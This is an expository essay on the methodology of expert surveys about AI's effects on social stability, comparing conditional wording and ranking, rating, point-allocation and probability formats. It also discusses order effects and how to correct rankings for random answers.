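In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that prices can mislead but thinks the problem is avoidable. He argues that it arises when someone makes a decision using information that appeared after traders set the price. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he recommends letting insiders trade, making the moment of decision clear, and randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that would otherwise pass. Because a random rejection carries no information about the state of the world, the outcomes that follow it show the effect of rejection itself. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, however,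 argues that the problem is serious enough to cripple futarchy.

Some of this dispute concerns only markets. Dynomight proposed a case with two coins. One lands heads 60% of the time, and the other is a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The organisers flip whichever coin has the higher price and refund the bets on the other. When Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market, traders paid more for the trick coin because they expected a refund if it turned out to be the kind that always lands tails. Survey respondents get no refunds, so they don't have this incentive. But they can still treat a fast takeoff as evidence of an arms race, so the question must be worded to make clear whether they should.

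Researchers cannot randomise takeoff speed, but they can ask survey respondents to imagine that an unforeseen technical accident determined it. This would remove the link between takeoff speed and earlier arms races, but it would also make every fast takeoff a surprise. It would be better to ask respondents to assume that relations between the leading AI powers are the same in the fast and slow cases until governments learn how fast the takeoff will be. Respondents can then still count any arms race caused by the speed itself.

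The conditional reading is sometimes the right one. Someone watching for early signs of unrest wants to know whether a fast takeoff would make unrest easier to predict, whatever its cause. A regulator wants the causal reading. Sarma and colleagues propose asking how AI timelines would change "under different investment, strategic, or diplomatic scenarios". Their question could be read either way, but the officials they write for mostly need the causal answer.

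The same issue affects LEAP's results. The median expert gave a 1% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 if progress to 2030 is slow, and 5% if it is rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute says such comparisons "partially identify the additional risk" from rapid progress. "Partially" is fair, because a world with rapid progress would probably also have more investment and fiercer competition. But forecasters argued in their written reasons that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt, so at least some of them seem to have read the question causally.

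At most one of the conditions will occur, so the forecasts for the others cannot be tested. If the takeoff is fast, someone can check the forecast for a fast takeoff, but not the forecast for a slow one. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) distinguishes between correctness for conditions people can observe and correctness for counterfactual ones they cannot. The paper also identifies an advantage of conditional forecasts. A published forecast can change the outcome it describes, for instance by alarming a government into action, and in some cases no unconditional forecast could then be correct. Forecasting separately for each course of action avoids this problem.

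### Premises that respondents reject

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to answer AI Impacts' 2023 survey after reading its questions. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many came from an "existential-risk perspective". In particular, some told respondents to assume that someone would eventually build high-level machine intelligence, which not every AI researcher takes for granted. He thought almost any result from those questions could support alarming conclusions, and he wanted careful analysis of each risk instead.

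A respondent can answer a question that assumes HLMI without believing HLMI is likely. Someone who thinks HLMI has a 20% chance of ever existing, and a 5% chance of proving catastrophic if it does, puts the overall chance of catastrophe by that route at 1%. A journalist or policymaker who reports the 5% without the condition overstates that person's estimate. AI Impacts also asked respondents when they expected HLMI, so a careful reader could take the condition into account. Dietterich's complaint therefore applies more strongly to careless reporting than to conditional questions in general.

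His refusal still shows a problem, because when people who reject a premise decline to take part, the remaining sample accepts it more readily than the field does. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, did take part and later regretted it. He complained that the survey gave no mechanism for human extinction and did not make clear what the hypothetical AI could do or when.

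Katja Grace replied to critics that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. This is a good reason to ask about the subject, but it doesn't address Dietterich's objection to the premise. Organisers could address that objection by first asking respondents how likely they think the premise is, and by letting those who reject it continue with the survey.

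The scenarios a survey offers can also act as a premise. LEAP's first survey in 2025 described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress to 2030 and asked what share of the panel would eventually choose each as the best match for actual progress. In the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a forum post, argued that this was already very fast progress and that leaving out an option for near-stagnation could lead respondents to expect faster progress.

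One of the report's authors replied that "best match" also covers slower worlds, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. This clarifies how to answer the question, but it doesn't show that the scale had no influence. Testing that would require a second version with different scenarios. Another problem is that the people who thought the slow scenario had already happened disagreed with the critic about the present as well as the future. A commenter proposed defining slow progress as no significant improvement since 2025, which would separate the two disagreements.

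The post led to one clear correction. The institute had reported a 23% chance of rapid progress, but it changed the wording because respondents had predicted that 23% of the panel would choose that scenario.

### Outcomes a question could name

A survey can ask about a specific outcome that an outsider could check, rather than about stability in general. LEAP's 2026 questions include several such outcomes, though each covers only part of what people mean by instability.

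| Measure | What it captures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| An AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage | Sudden disasters | Gradual decline, and unrest with no single triggering event |
| The death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years | Global catastrophe | Almost every war, coup and revolution in history |
| The number of the ten largest economies that the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index classes as authoritarian | Loss of democracy in powerful countries | Smaller countries, and disorder in countries that stay democratic |
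| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI | One form of criminal disruption | Unreported losses, and most losses outside the United States |

The Democracy Index measures the type of government and not its stability, so a secure dictatorship scores poorly and a democracy with weekly riots may still score well. The Fragile States Index and the World Bank's indicator of political stability and absence of violence, both long-running, come closer to the usual meaning of stability. Both rely partly on analysts' assessments, so a forecaster would partly be predicting how analysts will rate a country. Counts of coups or of deaths from political violence are easier to verify, but a government that used AI surveillance to prevent every protest would do very well on both counts.

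Even a checkable outcome needs exact wording. LEAP asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute didn't count the suspension because Anthropic had already released the models. Two forecasters who foresaw the order could have given different answers if one had overlooked the word "initial".

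### From a vague question to a usable one

Take the question "Would a fast takeoff make society less stable?" The following changes deal with the gaps one at a time.

1. **Define the condition.** Replace "fast takeoff" with a change between two thresholds: AI systems go from doing half of the research at leading AI companies to outperforming the best human experts at every cognitive task within 30 days. State that governments know a year ahead, and ask about a surprise takeoff separately.
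2. **Add the baseline.** Describe a second case in which the same change takes five years.
3. **Name the outcome.** Replace "society" and "stable" with deaths from political violence, or the overthrow of a government, in the ten largest economies. Exclude countries with recent violence or coups, because an existing conflict could otherwise settle the answer.
4. **Set the period.** Count ten years from the lower threshold in both cases, which leaves time for the slower change to finish.
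5. **Choose the causal reading.** Keep relations between the leading AI powers the same in both cases until governments learn the speed.
6. **Let respondents reject the premise.** Give them a way to mark a case as impossible.

The result is:

> Suppose AI systems are doing half of the research work at the leading AI companies. In case A, they outperform the best human experts at every cognitive task within 30 days. In case B, this takes five years. Governments learn a year in advance which case it will be, and until then relations between the leading AI powers are the same in both. For each case, how likely is it that, within the next ten years, political violence kills more than 1,000 people in a single year inside one of today's ten largest economies, or a coup or revolution overthrows its government? Countries where either has happened in the previous five years don't count. If you think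 a case is impossible, say so.

The organisers would still have to name someone to judge whether the AI had passed each threshold. They would also need a second outcome to detect a society that is peaceful only because nobody dares to protest. The question is already about 130 words long. Similar questions for all 43 conditions in Kilian's ten-minute survey would total roughly 5,600 words, far more than anyone could read and answer in that time. Organisers who want this much precision therefore have to ask about far fewer conditions.

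## Choosing between ranking, rating and probability questions

The rewritten question above asks for two probabilities, one for each speed of takeoff. Organisers could instead ask experts which case is worse, or ask them to score each one. The choice affects how long the survey takes and, more importantly, what organisers can learn from the answers. If the format doesn't record whether a condition helps or harms, recruiting more experts won't provide that information.

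| Format | What the respondent does | What the data contain | What they lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | Puts every condition in order, from most to least destabilising | The order of every pair | Direction and size of every effect |
| Rating | Scores each condition separately on a common scale | Rough size, and direction if the scale has a positive and a negative side | Differences between conditions with the same score |
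| Top three | Picks the three most destabilising conditions | Which conditions come to mind as worst | The order of the three, and all differences among the rest |
| Best-worst choice | Looks at a few conditions at a time and picks the most and least destabilising | Both ends of each small set | The order in the middle, and direction and size |
| Dividing 100 points | Spreads the points over rival scenarios, or over possible sizes of one effect | Relative weights, or the respondent's uncertainty | With rival scenarios, how likely or serious they are as a group |
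| Probability | Gives the chance of a named outcome under each condition | A number that someone may be able to check | Every effect outside the named outcome |

### Two experts with the same ranking

Suppose two experts judge three conditions on a scale from −3 (much less stable) to +3 (much more stable).

| Condition | Expert A | Expert B | Rank given by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | −3 | −1 | 1 (most destabilising) |
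| Concentrated control | −2 | +1 | 2 |
| Slow takeoff | −1 | +3 | 3 |

A and B give the same ranking in a survey, but A thinks all three conditions would make society less stable, while B thinks only a fast takeoff would. A would want a government to prevent concentrated control, while B might want the government to help bring it about. Surveying more people would not reveal this difference, because people like A and people like B would give the same rankings.

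A ranking also omits the size of each effect. A third expert might score the conditions −3, −0.2 and −0.1, meaning that only fast takeoff is worth worrying about, and still submit the same ranking as the other two.

No purely comparative format, including top-three and best-worst questions, can show whether respondents see an item as positive or negative overall. *Comparative judgments as an alternative to ratings* (2004) explains that people may judge one item more positively than another without finding either attractive.

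Adding "no change in stability" to the list as a fourth item would partly fix the problem. A would put it last, after all three conditions. B would put it second, between fast takeoff and concentrated control. An analyst could then see that A and B disagree about the direction of two effects, but not how large they think the effects would be.

The extra "no change" item needs a definition, because it could mean stability as it is today or stability in a world where AI stops improving. The survey also needs to allow ties with this item, or respondents who expect a condition to have no effect will have to invent an effect. Even with ties allowed, an expert who thinks concentrated control could go extremely well or extremely badly may rank it equal to "no change", the same answer given by an expert who is sure it would have no effect.

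### How much work a ranking takes

A full ranking of n conditions fixes the order of n(n−1)/2 pairs, which is 6 pairs for four conditions and 1,081 for the 47 that Kilian and colleagues usually count. Respondents don't have to consider every pair separately, since putting an arms race above monopolisation and monopolisation above cooperation also puts an arms race above cooperation. But probably no one could order 47 conditions with much care.

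Kilian avoided this by asking about the three or four conditions of one dimension at a time. With four dimensions of four conditions and ten of three, strict rankings would give the order of only 4 × 6 + 10 × 3 = 54 pairs, none of them across dimensions. If fast takeoff and an arms race each ranked first in their own dimension, the rankings wouldn't show which the panel thought worse.

*AI Alternative Futures* asked people in its 2022 survey to "rank or score" each condition, and the forms let them give two conditions the same answer. It was in effect a rating survey with ranking instructions. Its scores for different dimensions can be shown together in one table only because they are ratings.

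Shorter comparative formats save effort by leaving the order of some pairs unknown. If a respondent picks the most and least destabilising of four conditions, those two choices settle five of the six pairs, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown. Organisers can cover a long list with many overlapping sets of four. Picking three conditions from a list of 24 is quicker still, but it only places each of the three above the other 21, which settles 63 of the 276 pairs.

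Another option is to have each respondent compare only some of the pairs. *Scaled Paired Comparisons as an Alternative to Ratings and Rankings* tests such a method, which omits questions in a planned pattern to keep a large number of items manageable.

### Why one person's ranks depend on each other

The ranks that one person gives to n conditions always add up to n(n+1)/2. With four conditions the total is 10, so three of the ranks determine the fourth. A respondent who becomes more worried about an arms race can move it up only by moving another condition down.

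This creates correlations that have nothing to do with opinions. Suppose each condition is equally likely to land in each position, and opinions about one condition are unrelated to opinions about the others. Write v for the variance of each rank and c for the covariance between any two of them. The total never varies, so its variance is zero:

nv + n(n−1)c = 0, which gives a correlation of c/v = −1/(n−1)

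If experts ranked three conditions at random, the correlation between the ranks of any two would be expected to be −0.5. An analyst who didn't know this might conclude that experts who fear a fast takeoff tend not to worry much about concentrated control, when the ranking format alone would produce that pattern.

Because a condition's rank depends on how it compares with the others, rankings are also a poor way to track opinion over time. If experts came to think every condition was twice as dangerous, their rankings wouldn't change.

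### What a rating records

Ratings avoid these problems because a respondent can change one rating without changing the others. They also let researchers compare how worried different groups are. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) surveyed 120 AI experts and 400 registered US voters about the likelihood and impact of 18 AI risk scenarios. If both groups had only ranked the scenarios, the results would have shown whether voters and experts put them in the same order, but not whether voters were more worried overall.

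A rating still measures only what its scale's labels describe. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) reports a Delphi study on European AI governance whose first round, in spring 2024, had about 22 participants. They rated AI's expected impact on society from 1 (negligible) to 5 (transformative), with an average of 4.23, and the risks involved from 1 (negligible) to 5 (extreme), with an average of 3.95. The first scale measures the size of the impact but not whether it is good or bad, so respondents who expected great benefit and those who expected great harm could both answer 5. The second scale measures only harm. In the same round, the organisers used a ranking from 1 to 5 for a question about governance priorities.

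The other weakness of ratings is that people use scales differently. One expert may save the top score for human extinction while another gives it to anything alarming. Many respondents also give several items the same score, either because they consider them equal or because it is quicker than deciding between them.

### Experiments on ranking and rating

Most of the experimental evidence comes from surveys of personal values. The best-known test used the 1980 General Social Survey, which gave American adults different versions of a question about which qualities are desirable in a child. *The measurement of values in surveys* (Alwin and Krosnick, 1985) compares the results. *The Measurement of Values for Children*, apparently an earlier draft of the same research, gives a detailed account based on 973 parents.

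Two versions of the question used a shortened ranking of 13 qualities, such as honesty, obedience and curiosity. Respondents picked the three most desirable qualities and the best of those, then the three least important and the least important of all. The analysts turned these choices into scores from 5 to 1, so each respondent's scores always added up to 39. In the third version, respondents rated each quality separately on a five-point scale of importance.

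Ranking and rating gave almost the same average order. Honesty came first in both, and the correlation between the two orders was 0.966, where 1 would mean they were identical. Organisers who only want a group's average order may save time by using ratings, since ranking takes three times as long according to one estimate quoted in the draft.

The formats differed much more in what they showed about individuals. In the rankings, parents who favoured independence tended to place less value on obedience and good manners. In the ratings, parents who scored one group of qualities highly tended to score the other highly too (a correlation of 0.678). Parents' education, income, occupation, race and religion explained 44% of the variation in this contrast between independence and conformity in the rankings, but only 27% in the ratings. According to the draft, this is a point in favour of ranking.

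That conclusion seems reasonable for this question, but ranking had a built-in advantage. The statistical model for the rankings required the weights on the qualities to sum to zero, so any pattern it found would give some qualities positive weights and others negative ones. Parents who valued both independence and obedience more than most parents did could not show this in their rankings.

Using data from 466 adults in the same 1980 survey, Krosnick and Alwin (1988), in *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis*, tested whether the difference came from people who avoided hard choices by rating every quality as equally and highly desirable. When they removed these respondents, the ratings gave results much like those usually obtained from rankings. They concluded that ranking may be the better method for values. A defender of ratings could argue from the same result that ratings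 work well once the analyst excludes a minority of respondents. But some of those respondents may have meant what they said.

Improving the questions may be better than discarding respondents. In two mail-survey experiments with general-population samples, some respondents picked their most and least important values before rating the whole list. Their ratings were more spread out than those of people who only rated, and more strongly related to their other answers. In two other experiments, ranking the list before rating it also spread out the scores.

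Later researchers have not agreed on whether ranking or rating is better. Maio, Roese and colleagues (*Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values*, 1996) argued that ratings are more valid. Hino and Imai (*Ranking vs. Rating*, 2008) split a sample to retest both formats on a well-known set of questions about political values, and warned that researchers often neglect the dangers of applying factor analysis to rankings. Moors, Vriens and colleagues (*Two of a Kind*, 2016) had the same people answer in both formats and found the results more similar than researchers commonly believe.

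The two formats gave only partly similar results in a Dutch survey on work values. Moors, Vriens and Gelissen sorted respondents into groups with similar patterns of answers. Two groups appeared in both formats, one that cared more about the work itself and one that cared more about rewards such as pay. The other groups differed between the formats, which suggests that the way the question was asked helped create them.

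### How far this evidence applies to AI

People who rate values give most of them high scores, because nearly all values are good things. A list of AI conditions can include both good and bad ones, which should spread the ratings out. Kilian and colleagues' average scores ranged from 0.13 for cooperation to 0.88 for fast takeoff. Ratings are more likely to cluster when every item is a danger.

A tendency to rate everything high also means something different in the two fields. Values researchers usually treat it as a bias, and some correct for it by subtracting each person's own average from their scores. This correction would turn expert A's scores above from −3, −2 and −1 into −1, 0 and +1, wrongly implying that A thinks a slow takeoff would make society more stable. Someone who rates every AI condition as destabilising may simply be pessimistic about AI, and the correction removes that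 opinion from the data. Attaching a concrete example to each point on the scale is safer, because respondents then start with a similar idea of what each score means.

Forcing respondents to make distinctions is also a bigger worry with AI than with children's qualities, because most parents have thought about whether they want an honest child, but few people have considered whether a multipolar world would be more stable than an open-source one. If respondents have to rank conditions they have no view on, some will answer at random or follow the order on the page, and their answers will look as precise as everyone else's.

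### Dividing 100 points

The 2021 *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* asked for probabilities rather than just a ranking. Its organisers sent it to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 replied. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divided 100% among five scenarios and an "other" option. Three of the scenarios involved misaligned AI systems taking control of the future, and the remaining two were war and misuse.

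*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* reports a median answer of between 10% and 12.5% for each named scenario, and 20% for "other". Answers varied widely, and some respondents held stronger opinions than these medians suggest. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave 70% or more, and 77% of respondents gave at least one scenario 5% or less. A ranking would have put the scenario a respondent thought most likely in first place whether they gave it 25% or 70%.

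The organisers give a benchmark for this disagreement. If respondents had split evenly into six camps, each completely certain of a different option, the average distance from the mean would have been about 28 percentage points. The actual distance was between 9 and 18 points, depending on the scenario. Respondents also reported little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

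Dividing points has the same dependence problem as ranking, because one scenario can gain points only if another loses them. Sixty-nine percent of respondents said that, since entering the field, they had lowered their probability for a scenario named after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The organisers point out that these people may find that scenario no less plausible than before and just think another is more likely to happen first.

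The answers also don't show how large respondents think the overall danger is. A researcher who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and one who puts it at 50% could divide their points identically. The scenarios also must not overlap, and the organisers list doubts about this among the survey's limitations. A respondent who imagines a war that lets an AI system seize control might reasonably give the points to either the war scenario or the AI takeover scenario.

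Respondents can also spread the points over different sizes of one effect, as they did in Müller and Bostrom's question about the long-run impact of HLMI. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which machine learning researchers answered nearly the same question, with the outcomes numbered from +2 (extremely good) to −2 (extremely bad). This format records both the direction of the effect a respondent expects and how uncertain they are. A researcher who puts all the points on "more or less neutral" and one who splits them evenly between the two extremes both average 0, but their full answers differ.

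Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used this format in a Delphi study of 272 AI experts. For each risk, experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic (such as more than a million deaths). AI with dangerous capabilities and competition between AI developers had the same average severity, 3.49 out of 5, but experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm over five years and competition 16.6%. The error ranges overlap, so the difference may be due to chance, but a survey that asked for a single severity score could not have detected it.

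The scale had no options for positive effects, so an expert who thought centralised power would make society safer could only approximate that view by putting all 100 points on "negligible".

### Overreliance in 8th place and in 20th

Saeri and colleagues also asked experts to choose the three of the 24 risks that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked 8th by this measure but 20th by average severity. The ranks of other risks differed much less between the two measures. For example, AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice, picked by 26.8% of experts, and also ranked near the top for severity.

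The question format could explain the gap. A risk can rank high on a top-three question if some people feel strongly about it, even if everyone else ignores it. Suppose 15% of experts put overreliance in their top three and the other 85% think it trivial. Overreliance will rank above a risk that every expert considers the fourth worst, because no expert will select that risk. If the experts rated severity instead, the order of the two risks' average ratings would probably be reversed.

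But the two questions also differed in who answered them. All the experts could choose their top concerns from the full list of risks, while each rated severity only in areas where they had relevant knowledge, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. The experts who know most about overreliance may worry about it less than outsiders do. Saeri and colleagues suggest something similar, that risks outside people's own expertise may have stood out to them. They also suggest that experts had concerns that the severity scale didn't fully capture. Respondents asked what they are "most concerned about" can also consider how neglected a risk is or how likely it is to affect ordinary people.

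The severity order may also be unstable. The five highest averages are between 3.44 and 3.49, so small changes in the answers could reorder them. A proper test of the effect of question format would randomly assign experts with similar knowledge to one question or the other. A simpler check would look at the top three concerns of only those experts who rated the severity of overreliance.

### Probabilities

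An expert might give a 30% chance of serious unrest after a fast takeoff and a 15% chance after a slow one. These conditional forecasts show which takeoff the expert considers riskier and by how much. If experts are asked about the causal effect of takeoff speed, the difference of 15 percentage points estimates how much a policy that slowed the takeoff would reduce the risk.

Asking experts to divide points among levels of harm can serve the same purpose. Saeri and colleagues also asked experts to do this for a second scenario, in which organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts to address AI risks. The average chance experts gave to catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities was 12% in that scenario, about 10 percentage points lower than in the first.

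Organisers can ask for an exact figure or offer bands. Transpolitica's *Key open questions about the transition to AGI* asked for the probability that an incident involving AI would rapidly kill at least a billion people within ten years of AGI's creation. The options included "around 30%", "around 10%", "around 3%" and "around 1%", with two more between 1% and "absolutely zero". Close spacing at the low end matters for rare disasters, because a 1% risk and a 0.1% risk would justify very different policies. But someone who believes the probability is 20% has to choose between 10% and 30%.

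Some respondents objected to giving numbers. One wrote, "I am not sure how you can even go about assigning a percentage". The complaint is fair because the event has no precedent, but ranking and rating hide this difficulty without removing it. An expert who marks "greatly decrease" is also guessing, and the wording is too vague for anyone to check the guess. Respondents who can't choose one figure could give a range, and the survey should let them say they don't know.

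Probability questions measure only the chosen outcome. If the outcome is political violence that kills more than 1,000 people in a year, a condition that would cause small uprisings and one that would cause a world war could both get 10%. Organisers can add a second question with a higher threshold, but each extra question leaves less time to ask about other conditions.

### Matching the format to the purpose

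| Purpose | Format | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Cut a long list of conditions down to a few for scenarios | Best-worst choices in small sets, or a top three | A question about whether each chosen condition helps or harms |
| Put three or four conditions in order | Full ranking | "No change" as an item, with ties allowed |
| Learn which conditions help or harm, and roughly how much | Rating | A positive and a negative side, a concrete example for each point, and a request to pick the best and worst first |
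| Find out which of several rival scenarios seems most likely | 100 points divided among the scenarios | An "other" option and a separate question about the overall chance |
| Record how unsure experts are about the size of an effect | 100 points divided among levels of effect | Levels for good outcomes as well as bad |
| Decide how much to spend on preventing a condition | Probability of a named outcome with and without the condition | A second outcome or a higher threshold, to capture severity |
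| Build a record of who forecasts well | Probability of a named outcome | A deadline, and someone to decide whether it happened |

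## Errors in ranking answers and how to correct them

Some answers to ranking questions don't reflect what people think. In *Addressing Measurement Errors in Ranking Questions for the Social Sciences*, Atsusaka and Kim (2025) asked 1,082 American adults to rank four parts of their identity by importance and estimated that about 30% of the answers were random. Of 28 articles that used ranking questions in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2023, only three mentioned possible measurement errors.

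A random response is any ranking that doesn't depend on what the respondent thinks of the items, so it can look orderly. Someone who clicks straight down the page, ranking the first item 1 and the last item 4, has answered at random in this sense. Other respondents think about the items but misread the scale or guess. These errors show up differently in the data.

| Error | Sign in the data |
|---|---|
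| Answering in the order shown | Too many rankings that match the order on the screen, and items that do better when they appear early |
| Clicking in a pattern, such as a zigzag | The same shape of clicks on several questions, although the items have moved |
| Reversing the scale | A cluster of exact mirror images of the most common ranking |
| Ranking items the respondent has no view on | Often none, though familiar or impressive-sounding items may do well |
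| Fatigue on a long list | Lower ratings for later items, and more people giving up |

### How much the order of a list matters

The 1984 General Social Survey used the same 13 qualities of a child as the 1980 survey, but showed a third of its respondents the list in reverse. *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1987) compared the two groups. Good manners made the top three for 26% of people who saw it first on the list and 10% of those who saw it last, and its overall rank fell from fifth to eleventh. The share who put honesty in their top three fell from 66% to 48% when it moved from third on the list to eleventh.

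Krosnick and Alwin think many people choose the first acceptable answers they read instead of looking for the best ones. Two of their results fit this explanation. The bias toward early answers was stronger among people with less education and smaller vocabularies, who probably found the task harder. It almost disappeared when respondents picked the three least important qualities, having already read the list once.

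The order of a list can affect experts' ratings too. In *First in, best dressed*, Serenko and Bontis (2013) had 379 researchers rate 25 academic journals in their own field, using five versions of the list. Journals near the top received higher scores.

The order of whole sections can matter too. Brookes, Chalmers and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of question order on prioritisation of outcomes*, ran a randomised trial inside a Delphi study about which outcomes to measure in trials of oesophageal cancer surgery. Participants rated either the clinical or the patient-reported outcomes first. The median patient called 66% of the patient-reported outcomes essential when they came first, but 90% when they followed the clinical ones. Among health professionals, 20 of the 68 outcomes qualified for the next round under only one of the two orders, though chance must explain some of that difference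 because the groups had only 40 and 31 professionals.

Section order also affected whether professionals responded. The version that began with patient-reported outcomes was returned by 83% of them, but the other version by only 65%, even after a reminder.

A survey on ranked voting gives a more reassuring result about position, though not about patterns. In *Analyzing Ballot Order Effects When Voters Rank Candidates*, Atsusaka (2024) surveyed 258 people in Oakland and 354 in Alaska, where voters rank candidates instead of choosing one. He shuffled the candidates and tested whether each did better or worse in each position. Of 264 such effects, 91% were not statistically significant. But the samples were small. Each of Oakland's ten candidates appeared in any given position for only about 26 people, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

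Atsusaka also asked the Alaskans to rank the same candidates twice, under slightly different rules. In the two races, 31% and 37% of respondents gave the same pattern of clicks both times, although no more than 3% saw the candidates in the same order both times. With 24 possible patterns, chance alone is unlikely to produce a match rate near a third, so many of these respondents were probably following a shape on the grid.

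### Guessing and fatigue

In 1973, three economists at New York University asked a broad group of colleagues to rank economics journals and leave out any they didn't know. The list included two journals that didn't exist. *The Core Journals of Economics* (Diamond, 1988) reports that one of them, the *Journal of Economic and Statistical Theory*, finished in the top third, and the other, *Regional Studies and Economic Change*, in the bottom third.

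These economists guessed from the journals' titles, and their guesses were similar because their profession tends to rate theoretical journals above applied ones. An AI researcher who has never thought about a "multipolar" world could likewise guess from the word alone. Averaging doesn't remove shared guesses, so the result looks like a consensus.

Familiarity can raise an item's score. In a survey of 233 researchers, Serenko and Bontis found that people rated journals higher if they had published in them or reviewed for them. Safety researchers could likewise score fast takeoffs higher because they have worked on the subject, though their scores may also reflect greater knowledge of it.

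Long surveys also tire respondents. Berenbon, McHugh and Anyidoho (2024), in *Bias in job analysis survey ratings attributed to order effects*, studied a survey that presented blocks of job tasks in random order. Tasks that came later received lower average ratings. On two of the three rating scales, the drop was larger among people who didn't finish the survey. If an AI survey always puts international governance at the end, tired respondents may rate it as less important than they would have at the start.

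### What shuffling does to random answers

Atsusaka and Kim treat the observed rankings as a mixture of two groups. Write a for the share of answers that reflect what people think, and call these the real answers. For any particular ranking:

observed share = a × (its share among real answers) + (1 − a) × (its share among random answers)

The organisers see only the left-hand side. If every respondent sees the items in the same order, the organisers cannot tell what the random answers look like, so they don't know whether the error moves an item up or down the ranking.

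Shuffling the items separately for each respondent solves this part of the problem. Someone who always clicks straight down a list of three items is then equally likely to give any of the six possible rankings, because the survey is equally likely to show the items in any of six orders. The same is true of a zigzag or any other click pattern that doesn't depend on the items. With J items there are J! possible rankings (for four items, 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24), and a random answer has a 1/J! chance of being any particular one.

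The random answers are still in the data, though. Across all J! orders an item's average rank is (J + 1)/2, so:

observed average rank = a × (real average rank) + (1 − a) × (J + 1)/2

With four items, random answers pull every average rank towards 2.5. This makes people look more indifferent than they are, and collecting more responses doesn't help. All the averages move towards 2.5 by the same proportion, so their order should stay the same, apart from sampling error. Shuffling the items is therefore enough for organisers who want only the order, but finding out how far apart the items are also requires an estimate of a.

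### Estimating the random share with an anchor question

An anchor question is a second ranking question, next to the main one, with a known correct answer. Atsusaka and Kim asked people to rank four communities from smallest to largest: household, neighbourhood, city or town, and state. People who answer seriously should get this right, while people who answer at random will get it right one time in J!. So:

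share correct = a + (1 − a) × 1/J!

a = (share correct − 1/J!) / (1 − 1/J!)

Of the 1,082 respondents, 754 (69.7%) answered correctly, which gives a = 0.684 and a random share of 31.6%. To apply this figure to the identity question, Atsusaka and Kim have to assume that the share of random answers is the same in both questions. They don't have to assume that the same people answered randomly both times, which would be doubtful because only 36.5% of the people who failed one attention check in the survey also failed another.

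The main question asked respondents to rank political party, race, gender and religion. After the correction, gender ranked highest on average (1.64) and party lowest (3.27), and the gap between them was about one and a half times as large as in the raw data. Relationships between variables also became stronger. For example, the model predicted how likely a 40-year-old white male independent in the Northeast with some college education was to rank gender first, followed by race, party and religion. The most liberal such man was 16 percentage points more likely to give this order than the most conservative in the raw data, and 25 points more likely after the correction.

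The estimated share of random answers depends heavily on how one measures it. In their online appendix, Atsusaka and Kim compare six checks from the same survey.

| Check | Estimated share of random answers |
|---|---|
| Two attention checks, early in the survey | 14% and 15% |
| Rank four communities by size | 32% |
| Answer the identity question again | 34% |
| Copy an order given in the instructions | 49% |
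| Put four words in alphabetical order | 58% |

The last two tasks look the easiest, yet they had the most wrong answers. Atsusaka and Kim suspect that respondents saw them as trick questions and stopped cooperating. Using the alphabetical task for the correction would move gender's average rank to 1.14, which would mean that nearly every serious respondent put gender first, and that is hard to believe. The community question is the most sensible of the six, and the repeated question gives a similar figure, but the estimate of "about 30%" still depends on which check one trusts.

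Among the wrong answers, 117 people ranked the communities exactly backwards. If all the wrong answers were random, about 14 people would have given each wrong order. Roughly 100 of the 117 had therefore probably understood the question but reversed the scale.

If the respondents who reversed the anchor ranking reversed only that one, their identity rankings were fine, the share of random answers was about 21%, and the published correction is too strong. If they also reversed the identity ranking, the correction is too weak, because a reversed answer cancels out a real one, while a random answer only dilutes the results. Atsusaka and Kim allow analysts to count a suspiciously common wrong answer to the anchor question as correct, which gives the 21% figure. They recommend underestimating the random share when in doubt, because overestimating it exaggerates the findings.

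### An invented example with four takeoff conditions

All the numbers in this example are invented. A panel ranks four takeoff conditions from 1 (most destabilising) to 4 (least destabilising), in shuffled order, and 70% of its members answer an anchor question correctly. Then:

a = (0.70 − 1/24) / (1 − 1/24) ≈ 0.69

About 31% of the answers are random, and those answers average 2.5. If the observed average rank of fast takeoff is 1.6, its average among the real answers is:

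(1.6 − 0.31 × 2.5) / 0.69 ≈ 1.2

| Condition | Observed average rank | Corrected average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff (days) | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Takeoff over about a year | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Takeoff over about ten years | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Slow takeoff (several decades) | 3.4 | 3.8 |

The correction doesn't change the order, but it shows that the panel was much closer to unanimous about the highest- and lowest-ranked conditions than the raw averages suggest. The averages for the two middle conditions hardly change because they were already near 2.5.

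Without shuffling, the same opinions could have produced very different averages. If all the random respondents had clicked straight down a fixed list, fast takeoff would have averaged about 1.1 at the top of the list and 2.1 at the bottom. Listing takeoff speeds from slow to fast, which may seem natural to organisers, would put fast takeoff at the bottom, its worst position.

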